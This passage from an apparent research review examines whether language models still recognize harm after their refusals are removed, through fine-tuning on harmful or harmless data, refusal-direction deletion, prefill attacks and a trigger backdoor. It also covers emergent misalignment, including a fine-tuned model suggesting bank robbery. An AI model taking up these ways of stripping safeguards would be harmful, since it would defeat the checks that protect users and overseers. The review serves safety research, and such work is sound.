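The same reasoning may explain why safety training is shallow. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has started one, so training on whole refusals teaches it little after the opening words. They prove a version of this claim for two standard training methods, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after the first few. When they checked two Llama base models,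 the probabilities did rise sharply after the opening. However, they describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary text, which is far from near certainty, so real models fit the proof's assumption only roughly.

### How good is the evidence about first tokens?

If refusal depends mostly on the opening, giving a base model the opening of a refusal should make it behave like a safety-trained model. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. These models had no safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text how refusals usually continue.

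This shows that a few tokens could be enough, but not that real safety training works this way. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on the same harmful answers. At each token, they used KL divergence to measure how much the two models' predictions differed. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller later on.

They then tried to protect the opening of the response during harmful fine-tuning by changing the training objective so that the model's predictions for the first five tokens could change only a little, while later tokens were much freer to change. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The protected models could still learn harmless tasks such as summarizing conversations,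 so the method hadn't simply stopped them from learning. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of predictions because it shows that limiting changes to the opening helps refusal survive.

But the opening isn't all that matters. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, which extended the effect of safety training deeper into the reply. This model resisted several other attacks much better, including ones that force a reply to begin in a certain way. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on it, though often less well than on the original. Anyone who can keep training a model can presumably undo deeper safety training too.

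Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also switch to harmful content well after it has begun to refuse, if someone inserts a short harmful passage into the reply. Models seem to continue whatever kind of text they have just been writing, and this matters throughout the reply, though most obviously at the beginning. How far into a reply safety training has an effect also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

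The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says only that evidence from selected models and settings is compatible with a related idea, that training after pretraining changes a model's refusals more easily than its knowledge. Similar caution seems fair for the first-tokens hypothesis. The experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma support it well, but they don't show that every newer model refuses in the same way.

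The hypothesis also fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that activations at the last token of the chat template mainly separate requests by whether the model will refuse. The model computes the first token of its reply from these activations. Harmful fine-tuning and deleting the refusal direction might therefore interrupt the same late step and leave what the model computed about the request largely unchanged. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that models that give harmful responses may still represent information about safety.

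### Harmless examples can weaken refusal too

Training a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples.

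The damage depends on what the model learns from the new examples. Any further training might make a model forget some of its safety training, but this explains little of the damage. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in both collections and then training it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training on the collections' original answers.

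The damage also depends on which examples the model is trained on. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its responses from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after training on random Alpaca examples, 3.47 after training on carefully selected harmless examples, and 3.55 after training on harmful ones. Some especially damaging examples had very short answers. Guan and colleagues explain this with the first-tokens hypothesis, since an answer of a few tokens trains the model only on the opening of a response.

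*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation, based on how each example changes a model's behavior. When a model would refuse a harmful request and the example answer complies, training moves the model from refusal to compliance. A harmless request can have the same effect if the model would mistakenly refuse it, as some models do with the Python question from the first section. Training a model to answer such questions corrects these mistakes, but it may also teach the model to refuse less in general.

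Whether a model stops refusing harmful requests in general depends on what else it could learn from the examples. Wang and colleagues made two sets of harmless training requests, which Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% and 94% of the time. After training on the first set, the model complied with 69% of harmful requests from a separate test. After training on the second, it complied with only 5%. The requests in the second set shared a superficial pattern, so the model could learn to answer requests with that pattern and keep refusing others. The requests in the first set had no such pattern. Neither a large change from refusal to compliance nor the absence of a shared pattern was enough on its own to undo refusal in general. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

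This explanation is attractive because one mechanism covers both harmful and harmless data. But it leaves open whether the model learns to comply with requests it still recognizes as harmful, or learns to recognize fewer requests as harmful.

### How much safety scores vary

Small differences between fine-tuned models need careful interpretation because chance alone can produce them. Fraser and colleagues trained two open models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Every kind of training made the models substantially more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed, with the same data and settings.

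When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on the same trained model, its scores varied because models usually choose their words partly at random. The variation was generally larger after fine-tuning than before. A rise from 2% to 89% is far larger than this variation, but a difference of a few points between two training methods may be due to chance, especially if each was tried only once.

Fulfilling an unsafe request doesn't always produce a harmful response. Fraser and colleagues also measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. As they trained the Llama model on Dolly, it fulfilled more of the unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its answers to the hate-speech requests changed less. One answer that counted as fulfilling such a request was essentially harmless.

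### Does fine-tuning remove refusal and nothing else?

Deleting a direction requires two groups of requests but no answers, and a formula defines exactly which part of the activations is removed. Fine-tuning requires example answers and can change weights throughout the model, without a formula for what it removes. The answers also teach the model things besides compliance. For example, after Guan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on one-token answers, it gave one-word replies to harmful questions, which would be of little use.

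Training on so few examples can also harm a model's general abilities. Guan and colleagues found that Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well chat models answer varied questions, fell from 5.40 to 3.62 after training on 100 harmful examples. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples instead lowered the score to 3.61 without making the model more harmful. So the drop probably comes from training on a small, narrow set of answers and has little to do with losing refusals. The damage still complicates later tests of harm recognition, because a model that answers questions badly may also answer questions about harm badly.

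A model can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping the ability to refuse them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The model then gave harmful responses to 90.9% of requests with the trigger and 7.6% of those without it. It must have kept some way of refusing, which the trigger switched off. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning could work similarly, with every harmful request acting as a trigger, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

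Fine-tuning can also affect how well a model produces harmful content. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. They set these weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, to zero. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even with refusal also disabled, though in that case they often produced incoherent text. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, so producing harmful content and recognizing it depend at least partly on different weights.

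Training these damaged models on a few harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore repair a model's ability to carry out a harmful request, as well as stop it from refusing. An undamaged model may have little to repair. But when a fine-tuned model gives better harmful answers than one with a deleted direction, it might be because the fine-tuned model is better able to carry out the request, not because its refusal was removed more completely.

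### Training on insecure code

A model can also become harmful without being trained to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests, paired with answers containing security flaws that were neither requested nor mentioned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the trained model then behaved in toxic ways on general questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

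Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals because it appears in answers to questions outside the training topic. People who try to overcome a model's refusals usually want an answer to a particular harmful request, as *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The user had asked for nothing illegal, so there was no harmful request to refuse.

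Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its developers had removed refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every request. On 44 questions that might bring out malicious behavior, it scored 7% for misalignment. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as dangerous advice to a vulnerable user, and its answers showed no general malice. A model can therefore comply with harmful requests and still behave fairly normally when nobody asks for harm.

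When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only model on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the version with safety training. Losing refusals can't have caused its misalignment, because it had never learned to refuse. The comparison is weaker evidence about models that lose their refusals through harmful fine-tuning, which might behave differently outside harmful requests.

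The two kinds of training also seem to change different things inside a model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes related work in which models trained on different narrow tasks ended up with a shared representation of general misalignment. Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights before training a model on a narrow task. The model could still learn the task but showed less misalignment outside it. These results suggest that emergent misalignment changes the kind of character the model imitates, which is a broader change than no longer refusing harmful requests.

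The broader misalignment that can follow training on insecure code also occurs less reliably than the loss of refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and compared the results to avoid counting ordinary fine-tuning damage as misalignment. The models completed sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship after training on secure code, but described an armed attack after training on insecure code. Only this model and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently misaligned in each of two training runs.

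The misalignment also came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 updates but was not yet measurably misaligned. Llama 2 lost most of its refusals within six updates on harmful examples. The models and training data differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model can lose its refusals before its character changes broadly.

A model trained to comply with harmful requests is therefore a better choice for the limiting case than one trained on insecure code. The insecure-code model may give harmful answers because it is acting out a malicious character, which could also change its answers to questions about harm. Even a model trained only to comply needs a check on how it responds to harmless requests. If someone fine-tunes it through a company's service, that check has to rely on its answers, because outsiders can't see its activations.

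## How can harm recognition be measured once a model no longer refuses?

A refusal is the most visible sign that a model may have recognized harm, but a model edited to stop refusing no longer gives that sign. Researchers can instead ask the model whether a request is harmful, look in its activations for a difference between harmful and harmless requests, or steer it by changing those activations to see whether its judgment changes. Asking needs only black-box access, while the other two methods need the weights.

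Any of these tests has to include harmless requests, because a model that labels every request harmful would correctly label all the harmful ones without distinguishing them from the harmless ones.

### Asking the model

Unedited chat models are very accurate when asked directly whether a request is harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, asked three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. These were plain requests from standard collections, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would classify harder cases such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

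Correctly answering whether a request is harmful shows only that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones when asked. The question brings up harm, so it may prompt a judgment that the model wouldn't make when it simply receives the request and carries it out.

The answer may also be imitation. A model trained on many texts in which people call fraud harmful can repeat that verdict even if the verdict plays no part in how it handles a request for help with fraud. This is a bigger problem for the claim that a model recognized the harm while complying than for recognition as defined earlier, since the model still has to distinguish fraud from honest business to give the right verdict in each case.

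Deleting the refusal direction may directly change how a model answers when asked whether a request is harmful. The edit affects every token, including those in the question and the reply. The direction may also influence whether the model answers "yes" or "no", so an edited model might say "yes" more often regardless of the question. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples might instead have learned to treat every request as acceptable. Researchers can check for such biases by wording the question both ways, so that "yes" means harmful in one version and harmless in the other.

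Small models also sometimes ignore the question and answer the request instead. Because of this, Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the wording of their reply inversion task to each model. The next section describes this task, which tests a model's stated judgments.

### Two positions in the prompt

Researchers can read a model's activations without asking it any questions, but they have to choose which token to read them at. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template.

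They chose these positions after noticing that models refuse less when the template tokens after the request are missing. Without these tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B. The models may form much of their refusal while processing the template. But a prompt without its usual ending is also unlike the prompts in the models' chat training, and this could lower the refusal rate by itself.

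The way activations cluster provides better evidence. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. These averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the distance between them can't show which of the two the activations track. Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused can help distinguish them. The table shows which average the activations for each of these were closer to.

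| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last token of the template. Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses therefore switch groups between the two positions. This pattern held on average in all three models, although in Llama 2 the switch appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and every token of the template after it. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of request grouped by harmfulness in every model.

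The requests came from different collections, so some of the closeness may come from similar wording. The refused harmless requests were from XSTest, and the average for accepted harmless requests included other XSTest questions. Wording can't easily explain the switch, though, because it would have to matter much more at one position than at the other.

The last token also varies from request to request, unlike the last token of the template. If the harmful requests in a collection more often lack a final full stop, for example, punctuation will account for part of the difference between the averages.

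Later work supports the distinction between the positions but suggests that it is clearer in some models than in others. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that, in attacks spread over several turns, directions taken from the request separated the cases better than directions taken after it. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal were most clearly separate in Llama and Gemma models and less so in Mistral and Qwen.

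### The harmfulness and refusal scores

Zhao and colleagues turn the clustering into a score for each request. At every layer, they take the activations at the last token of the request and compute

layer score = similarity to the average harmful request − similarity to the average harmless request

Suppose that at one layer a request has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the harmful average and 0.61 to the harmless one. The layer score is 0.82 − 0.61 = 0.21, which is positive, so the request is closer to the harmful average.

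The harmfulness score is the mean of the scores for all the model's layers. For a model whose three layers scored 0.21, 0.15 and −0.06, it would be 0.30 / 3 = 0.10. The mean doesn't show that the last layer's score is negative, so the individual layer scores are still worth checking.

The refusal score, taken at the last token of the template, works the same way but compares the request with the averages for refused and accepted requests. If a request has a harmfulness score of 0.10 and a refusal score of −0.12, the model represents it as harmful but is likely to accept it. If recognition survives refusal removal, harmful requests should have positive harmfulness scores and negative refusal scores in an edited model.

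In the unedited Llama 2, the two scores mostly rose together across ordinary requests. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly low harmfulness scores. Many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive harmfulness scores, but others did not, so the model may have failed to recognize some of them as harmful.

Zero is a convenient dividing line for the harmfulness score, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best one may lie elsewhere. The problem appears when they use the score to classify messages from ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and chatbots. Llama 2's score correctly classified 72.7% of the unsafe messages but only 35.3% of the safe ones. Llama 3's correctly classified 83.5% of the safe messages but only 31.7% of the unsafe ones.

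The score also depends heavily on which harmful requests go into the average. Qwen2's score identified only 21.5% of the sexual content in OpenAI's set of texts for testing content moderation. It identified 94.1% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of similar examples to the harmful average. Since the model itself hadn't changed, it must already have represented the difference between this content and harmless text.

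Models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A request may therefore score low because the harmfulness direction was averaged over other kinds of harm. The score is more trustworthy for comparing the same requests before and after an edit than for deciding whether any one request registers as harmful. These results all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

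### Does a probe read harm or alarming words?

A probe can learn its own rule from labeled activations instead of comparing them with two averages. Researchers usually keep probes simple because a sufficiently powerful probe may succeed because of what it learns itself rather than what the model represents (Lee and Kondor, 2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*).

Even a simple probe can detect wording rather than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. But a program that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, and probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words, scored between 94% and 98%.

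The probes then failed on other collections. After training on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca, they identified at most 7.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests in any of seven models, which is worse than random guessing. They must have learned some other difference between the training sets, perhaps that between questions and instructions, which led them to classify most of HarmBench's harmful requests as harmless.

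To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless requests as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied on the phrasing of the original requests, although the paraphrases may also have raised accuracy by removing some odd English.

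Yet when Wang and colleagues asked models directly about the HarmBench requests, the models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly, so they could recognize harm that the probes had failed to detect. A probe that stops working after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost harm recognition.

A probe may also succeed by responding to alarming words rather than to harm. Kwon (2026) tested for this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a study of prefill attacks, which force a model's reply to begin with words of agreement. He trained a probe to separate harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, from harmless Alpaca instructions, then tried it on XSTest, whose safe requests sound like unsafe ones.

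The probe gives each request a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as harmful. XSTest's safe requests averaged 0.21, with only 12% above 0.5, while its unsafe requests averaged 0.49. For a random pair of one safe and one unsafe request, the probe would score the unsafe one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Safe and unsafe requests can share an alarming word, as in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", so the scores must depend on more than vocabulary.

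The probe also doesn't transfer well. It gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97 but XSTest's unsafe requests only 0.49, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss many harmful requests with different phrasing. Kwon tried to fix this by adding harmful requests from a second collection to the training data. The new probe caught more of the unsafe requests, but its false positive rate on XSTest's safe requests rose from 12% to 64%.

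Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on the same set of safe requests. They used different models and training data than Kwon did, and a probe's training data alone can evidently change the result a lot.

Kwon also compared AdvBench requests that contained alarming words with others that didn't. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of them, and the average probe scores were almost identical, at 0.983 and 0.982, so alarming words probably don't explain the high scores. But both groups have AdvBench's phrasing, the kind of cue that misled Wang and colleagues' probes. The XSTest result is better evidence that the probe detects harm, though its numbers are less impressive.

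The probe also doesn't seem to be just detecting refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of the safe requests that sounded harmful, but the probe gave them an average score of only 0.23.

### Does the model use what a probe reads?

A property can be readable from a model's activations without affecting what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use the information a probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that earlier researchers tested this by deleting such information, and found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily match the information's importance to the model's task.

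A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used probes to look for object counts in image models trained to count. In the middle layers, the probes could read little from the vectors for the objects, but changing those vectors flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, the probes could read the count from the object vectors, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

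Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token. This made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Refusal alone can't show that the model's judgment changed, since adding the refusal direction also makes it refuse harmless requests. Researchers also have to ask the steered model a question about harm.

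Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions, because adding any large enough vector may disturb a model. When Kwon added a harm direction to the replies of a model under a prefill attack, the model again refused 48% of harmful requests. Random directions of the same length restored refusals for 14% on average, but one of the 24 he tried reached 60%. The harm direction has a real effect, but a test against a single random direction could easily have missed or exaggerated it.

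A direction that can be used to detect harm accurately can still be a poor way to control a model. Kwon also added the harm direction throughout the text, including the request. The best setting restored refusal for 83% of harmful requests but made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. If steering makes a model refuse or misjudge harmless requests, we can't assume that the direction represents only harm.

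*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a reason not to put much weight on the small overlap between harmfulness and refusal directions, which researchers often cite as evidence that the two represent different things. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found an average cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in four models varied mostly along 9 to 15 dimensions at the end of the template, but along more than 33 at the tokens of the request itself. The decision to refuse occupies different positions and a different part of the space from the information about the request, so the two directions would probably overlap little even if refusal depended on harmfulness.

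Kwon had to withdraw a conclusion of this kind. He first found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the directions for harm and refusal on XSTest, and took it as a sign that refusal depends on a separate feature. But the mismatch between harm and refusal on XSTest comes mainly from models refusing safe requests that sound alarming, so his refusal direction partly reflected alarming words. The evidence from steering and from the two token positions is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this measure.

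### Comparing a model before and after an edit

An edit can change how a model represents information without removing it. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical outputs can still use different coordinates in their final layer. A probe trained on one may therefore fail on the other.

Reblitz-Richardson observed a shift like this during the ordinary training of OLMo-3 7B. Instruction fine-tuning caused a rotation of about 40 degrees in the directions that separate moral from neutral text, but probes trained separately at each stage still detected moral content perfectly.

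A probe trained on the original model can therefore fail on an edited one even though the information is intact. A probe trained on the edited model can find the information in its new place, but this doesn't show that the model still uses it as before. It is safer to use both. If the old probe still works, the representation has probably changed little. If only the new one works, researchers need a steering test or a direct question to show that the information still affects the model's answers.

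A probe's accuracy can also stay perfect while a model's recognition of harm gradually weakens. Reblitz-Richardson's probe scored 100% at all 25 training stages he examined, so its accuracy couldn't have shown whether moral content was becoming easier or harder to read. A graded measure like the harmfulness score can fall even while every request is still classified correctly.

An edited model should be compared with its own unedited version, because similar models can behave differently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. The rate at which each jailbreak prompt avoided refusal had a correlation of 0.811 between these models, compared with 0.984 between copies that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of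 their later training examples.

### Models that comply without any attack

Ordinary models sometimes help with harm they recognize. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five unedited open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, without jailbreaks, on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. For each scenario, Bugaud asked the model to identify and analyze the harm in one prompt and to help cause it in another.

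Gemma 3 27B rated the responses on scales from 1 to 5. The gap in the table is the share of the 100 model-scenario pairs in which the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm on one prompt and at least 3 for harmful guidance on the other.

| Area | Requests for help that received harmful guidance | Harm identified but guidance given |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
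| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labor | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The gap grows with the share of requests that receive guidance. Its range of 4% to 79% therefore probably reflects how readily the models comply in each area more than how well they recognize the harm. Bugaud notes, only as a correlation, that the areas with the most refusals have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States, while surveillance and scientific fraud mostly don't. The prompts in those two areas also more often presented the harm as an engineering problem.

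Compliance rates were much lower in five commercial models that Bugaud tested through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, and was again highest overall for scientific fraud and surveillance. Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, so these figures describe the product rather than the models alone.

The study doesn't establish that a model recognized the harm at the moment it gave guidance. The model identified the harm in response to a separate prompt that had already described the situation as harmful, which makes the task easier. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five open models, and no human checked its scores. A second model agreed closely with it about which of 140 responses gave harmful guidance.

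Even so, the results matter for choosing requests to test an edited model. If the model can explain what is wrong with a surveillance scheme and then helps design one, the edit may have changed nothing, since the original model might well have done the same. Requests that the original reliably refuses make a better test.

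## Does a model still judge requests harmful after its refusal direction is deleted?

If a model's representation of harm overlaps with the refusal direction, deleting that direction weakens the representation too. We can calculate by how much with simple geometry. Experiments on steered and edited models offer some evidence of whether the loss changes their judgments, but most measure something slightly different from harm recognition, so their results need interpretation.

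### How much of the harm reading the deletion removes

Let r be the refusal direction and h the harmfulness direction, both rescaled to length 1. A request's harm reading is h·x, the projection of its activations x onto h. Because both directions have length 1, their cosine similarity is c = h·r. Deleting r turns x into x' = x − r(r·x), so the new harm reading is

h·x' = h·x − (h·r)(r·x) = h·x − c(r·x)

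The reading therefore falls by c times the request's projection onto r. Suppose a harmful request has h·x = 4 and r·x = 5. Its harm reading falls to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 if c = 0.1, and to 4 − 4 = 0 if c = 0.8.

A harmless request with h·x = 1 and r·x = 0 still has a reading of 1 after the deletion. If c = 0.1, the harmful request's reading is higher, at 3.5. If c = 0.8, the harmful request's reading is 0, so a probe that uses only h would rank the harmless request as more harmful.

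Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, which is close to the milder case. By comparison, the average cosine between a request's activations and the refusal direction was 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted. Based on these numbers, deleting the refusal direction should remove little of the harm reading.

### Why one cosine can't settle the question

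A small cosine doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the loss also depends on r·x. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured the change in activations that accompanies refusal in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The change was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, but its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, where the cosine was 0.095. If the whole change lay along r, deleting it would shift the harm reading at layer 18 by about 0.095 × 81.7 ≈ 7.8. Whether 7.8 is a lot depends on how far apart the harm readings of harmful and harmless requests are at that layer.

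In the same model, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, relative to the spread within each group. Later layers may have used this harm information before the refusal component became large. If so, deleting the refusal direction may do only limited damage to the model's judgment of harm.

An average cosine can also hide differences between layers. *HARC* reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, so they must overlap more in some earlier layers, which the standard deletion also acts on.

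The choice of token affects the measured similarity even more. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Their cosine was 0.977 when he took both from the last token of the request, but 0.16 when he took the refusal direction from a later position. He discounts the high figure because he computed those two directions from overlapping sets of examples, which makes them almost identical by construction. The low figure in Llama 2 has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues computed both of their directions largely from refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, and mainly changed the token at which they read the activations, so part of the difference between the directions may reflect the difference between the tokens.

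The formula's biggest limitation is that it describes a single layer. Arditi and colleagues delete the direction at every layer, so each layer works from activations that the earlier deletions have already changed. If some layer uses the refusal component to compute part of the harm signal, the deletion will weaken that signal even when h and r are exactly at right angles. A later layer could also recover harm information from parts of the activations that the deletion leaves unchanged. Only an experiment can show which of these effects matters.

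### The reply inversion task

Ordinary replies make it hard to tell whether a direction represents harm or refusal, because adding either one can make a model refuse, and "No" could mean either "this is harmful" or "I won't". Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply inversion task, in which the two directions have opposite effects. They append a question to the request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

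"No" now means the request is harmless. Adding a direction that represents harm should push the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the model produce refusal words should push it toward "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2 7B.

| Request | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Moves from "No" to "Certainly" |
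| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays at "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | Tends to move to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Moves from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Stays at "Certainly" |

Steering against harmfulness made the model call harmful requests harmless, while steering against refusal did not. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3 8B and when they reworded the question. They conclude that the refusal direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal, and that the model judges harm separately.

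The result for harmful requests with the refusal direction subtracted matters most here because it comes closest to deleting the direction, but it is less conclusive than it looks. The subtraction also moved answers for harmless requests toward "Certainly", so it may simply make the model more likely to use agreeable words. If so, the model would answer "Certainly" to a harmful request whether or not it still recognized the harm. Reversing the wording of the question would test this.

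Zhao and colleagues also applied the two directions differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token of the input, including the question and the end of the template, because it had almost no effect when they applied it only to the request. That weak result is arguably better evidence for their conclusion, because it comes from changing the request's own activations without directly changing those of the tokens just before the answer. Still, a direction may do nothing at the request's tokens for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for example if the model forms its refusal only at the template tokens.

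The effect of steering also depends on the kind of harm. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence, Qwen2 answered "No" to all the harmful requests in that category. It answered "No" to only 32% of those requests when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning, and to 52% when they subtracted the average direction across all categories. The cosine c may therefore differ between categories, and deleting the refusal direction could weaken recognition of some harms more than others.

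Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task with mixed results. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and, at first, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But when he reran the Llama test with vectors of equal length and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them toward "safe". He rests his causal claim on Qwen alone, which seems right. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier model, Llama 3 8B, so the failure doesn't directly contradict their result, but it makes that result less certain for Llama models.

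*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that steering models along a "recognition axis" made them interpret ambiguous inputs more negatively and often add warnings. Without the attention heads that carry refusal, even very strong steering along this axis produced no refusals. But adding the harmfulness direction to an otherwise intact Llama 3 did produce refusals. Both results make sense if the model first recognizes harm and a separate, later step turns that recognition into refusal.

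### Why steering is different from deletion

In these experiments, steering against a direction shifts the activations by the same amount whatever they contain, whereas deleting the direction sets every request's projection onto it to 0. Steering can therefore change the projection more drastically. If a request has r·x = 5 and a researcher subtracts 8, its projection becomes −3, which may be lower than that of any ordinary harmless request.

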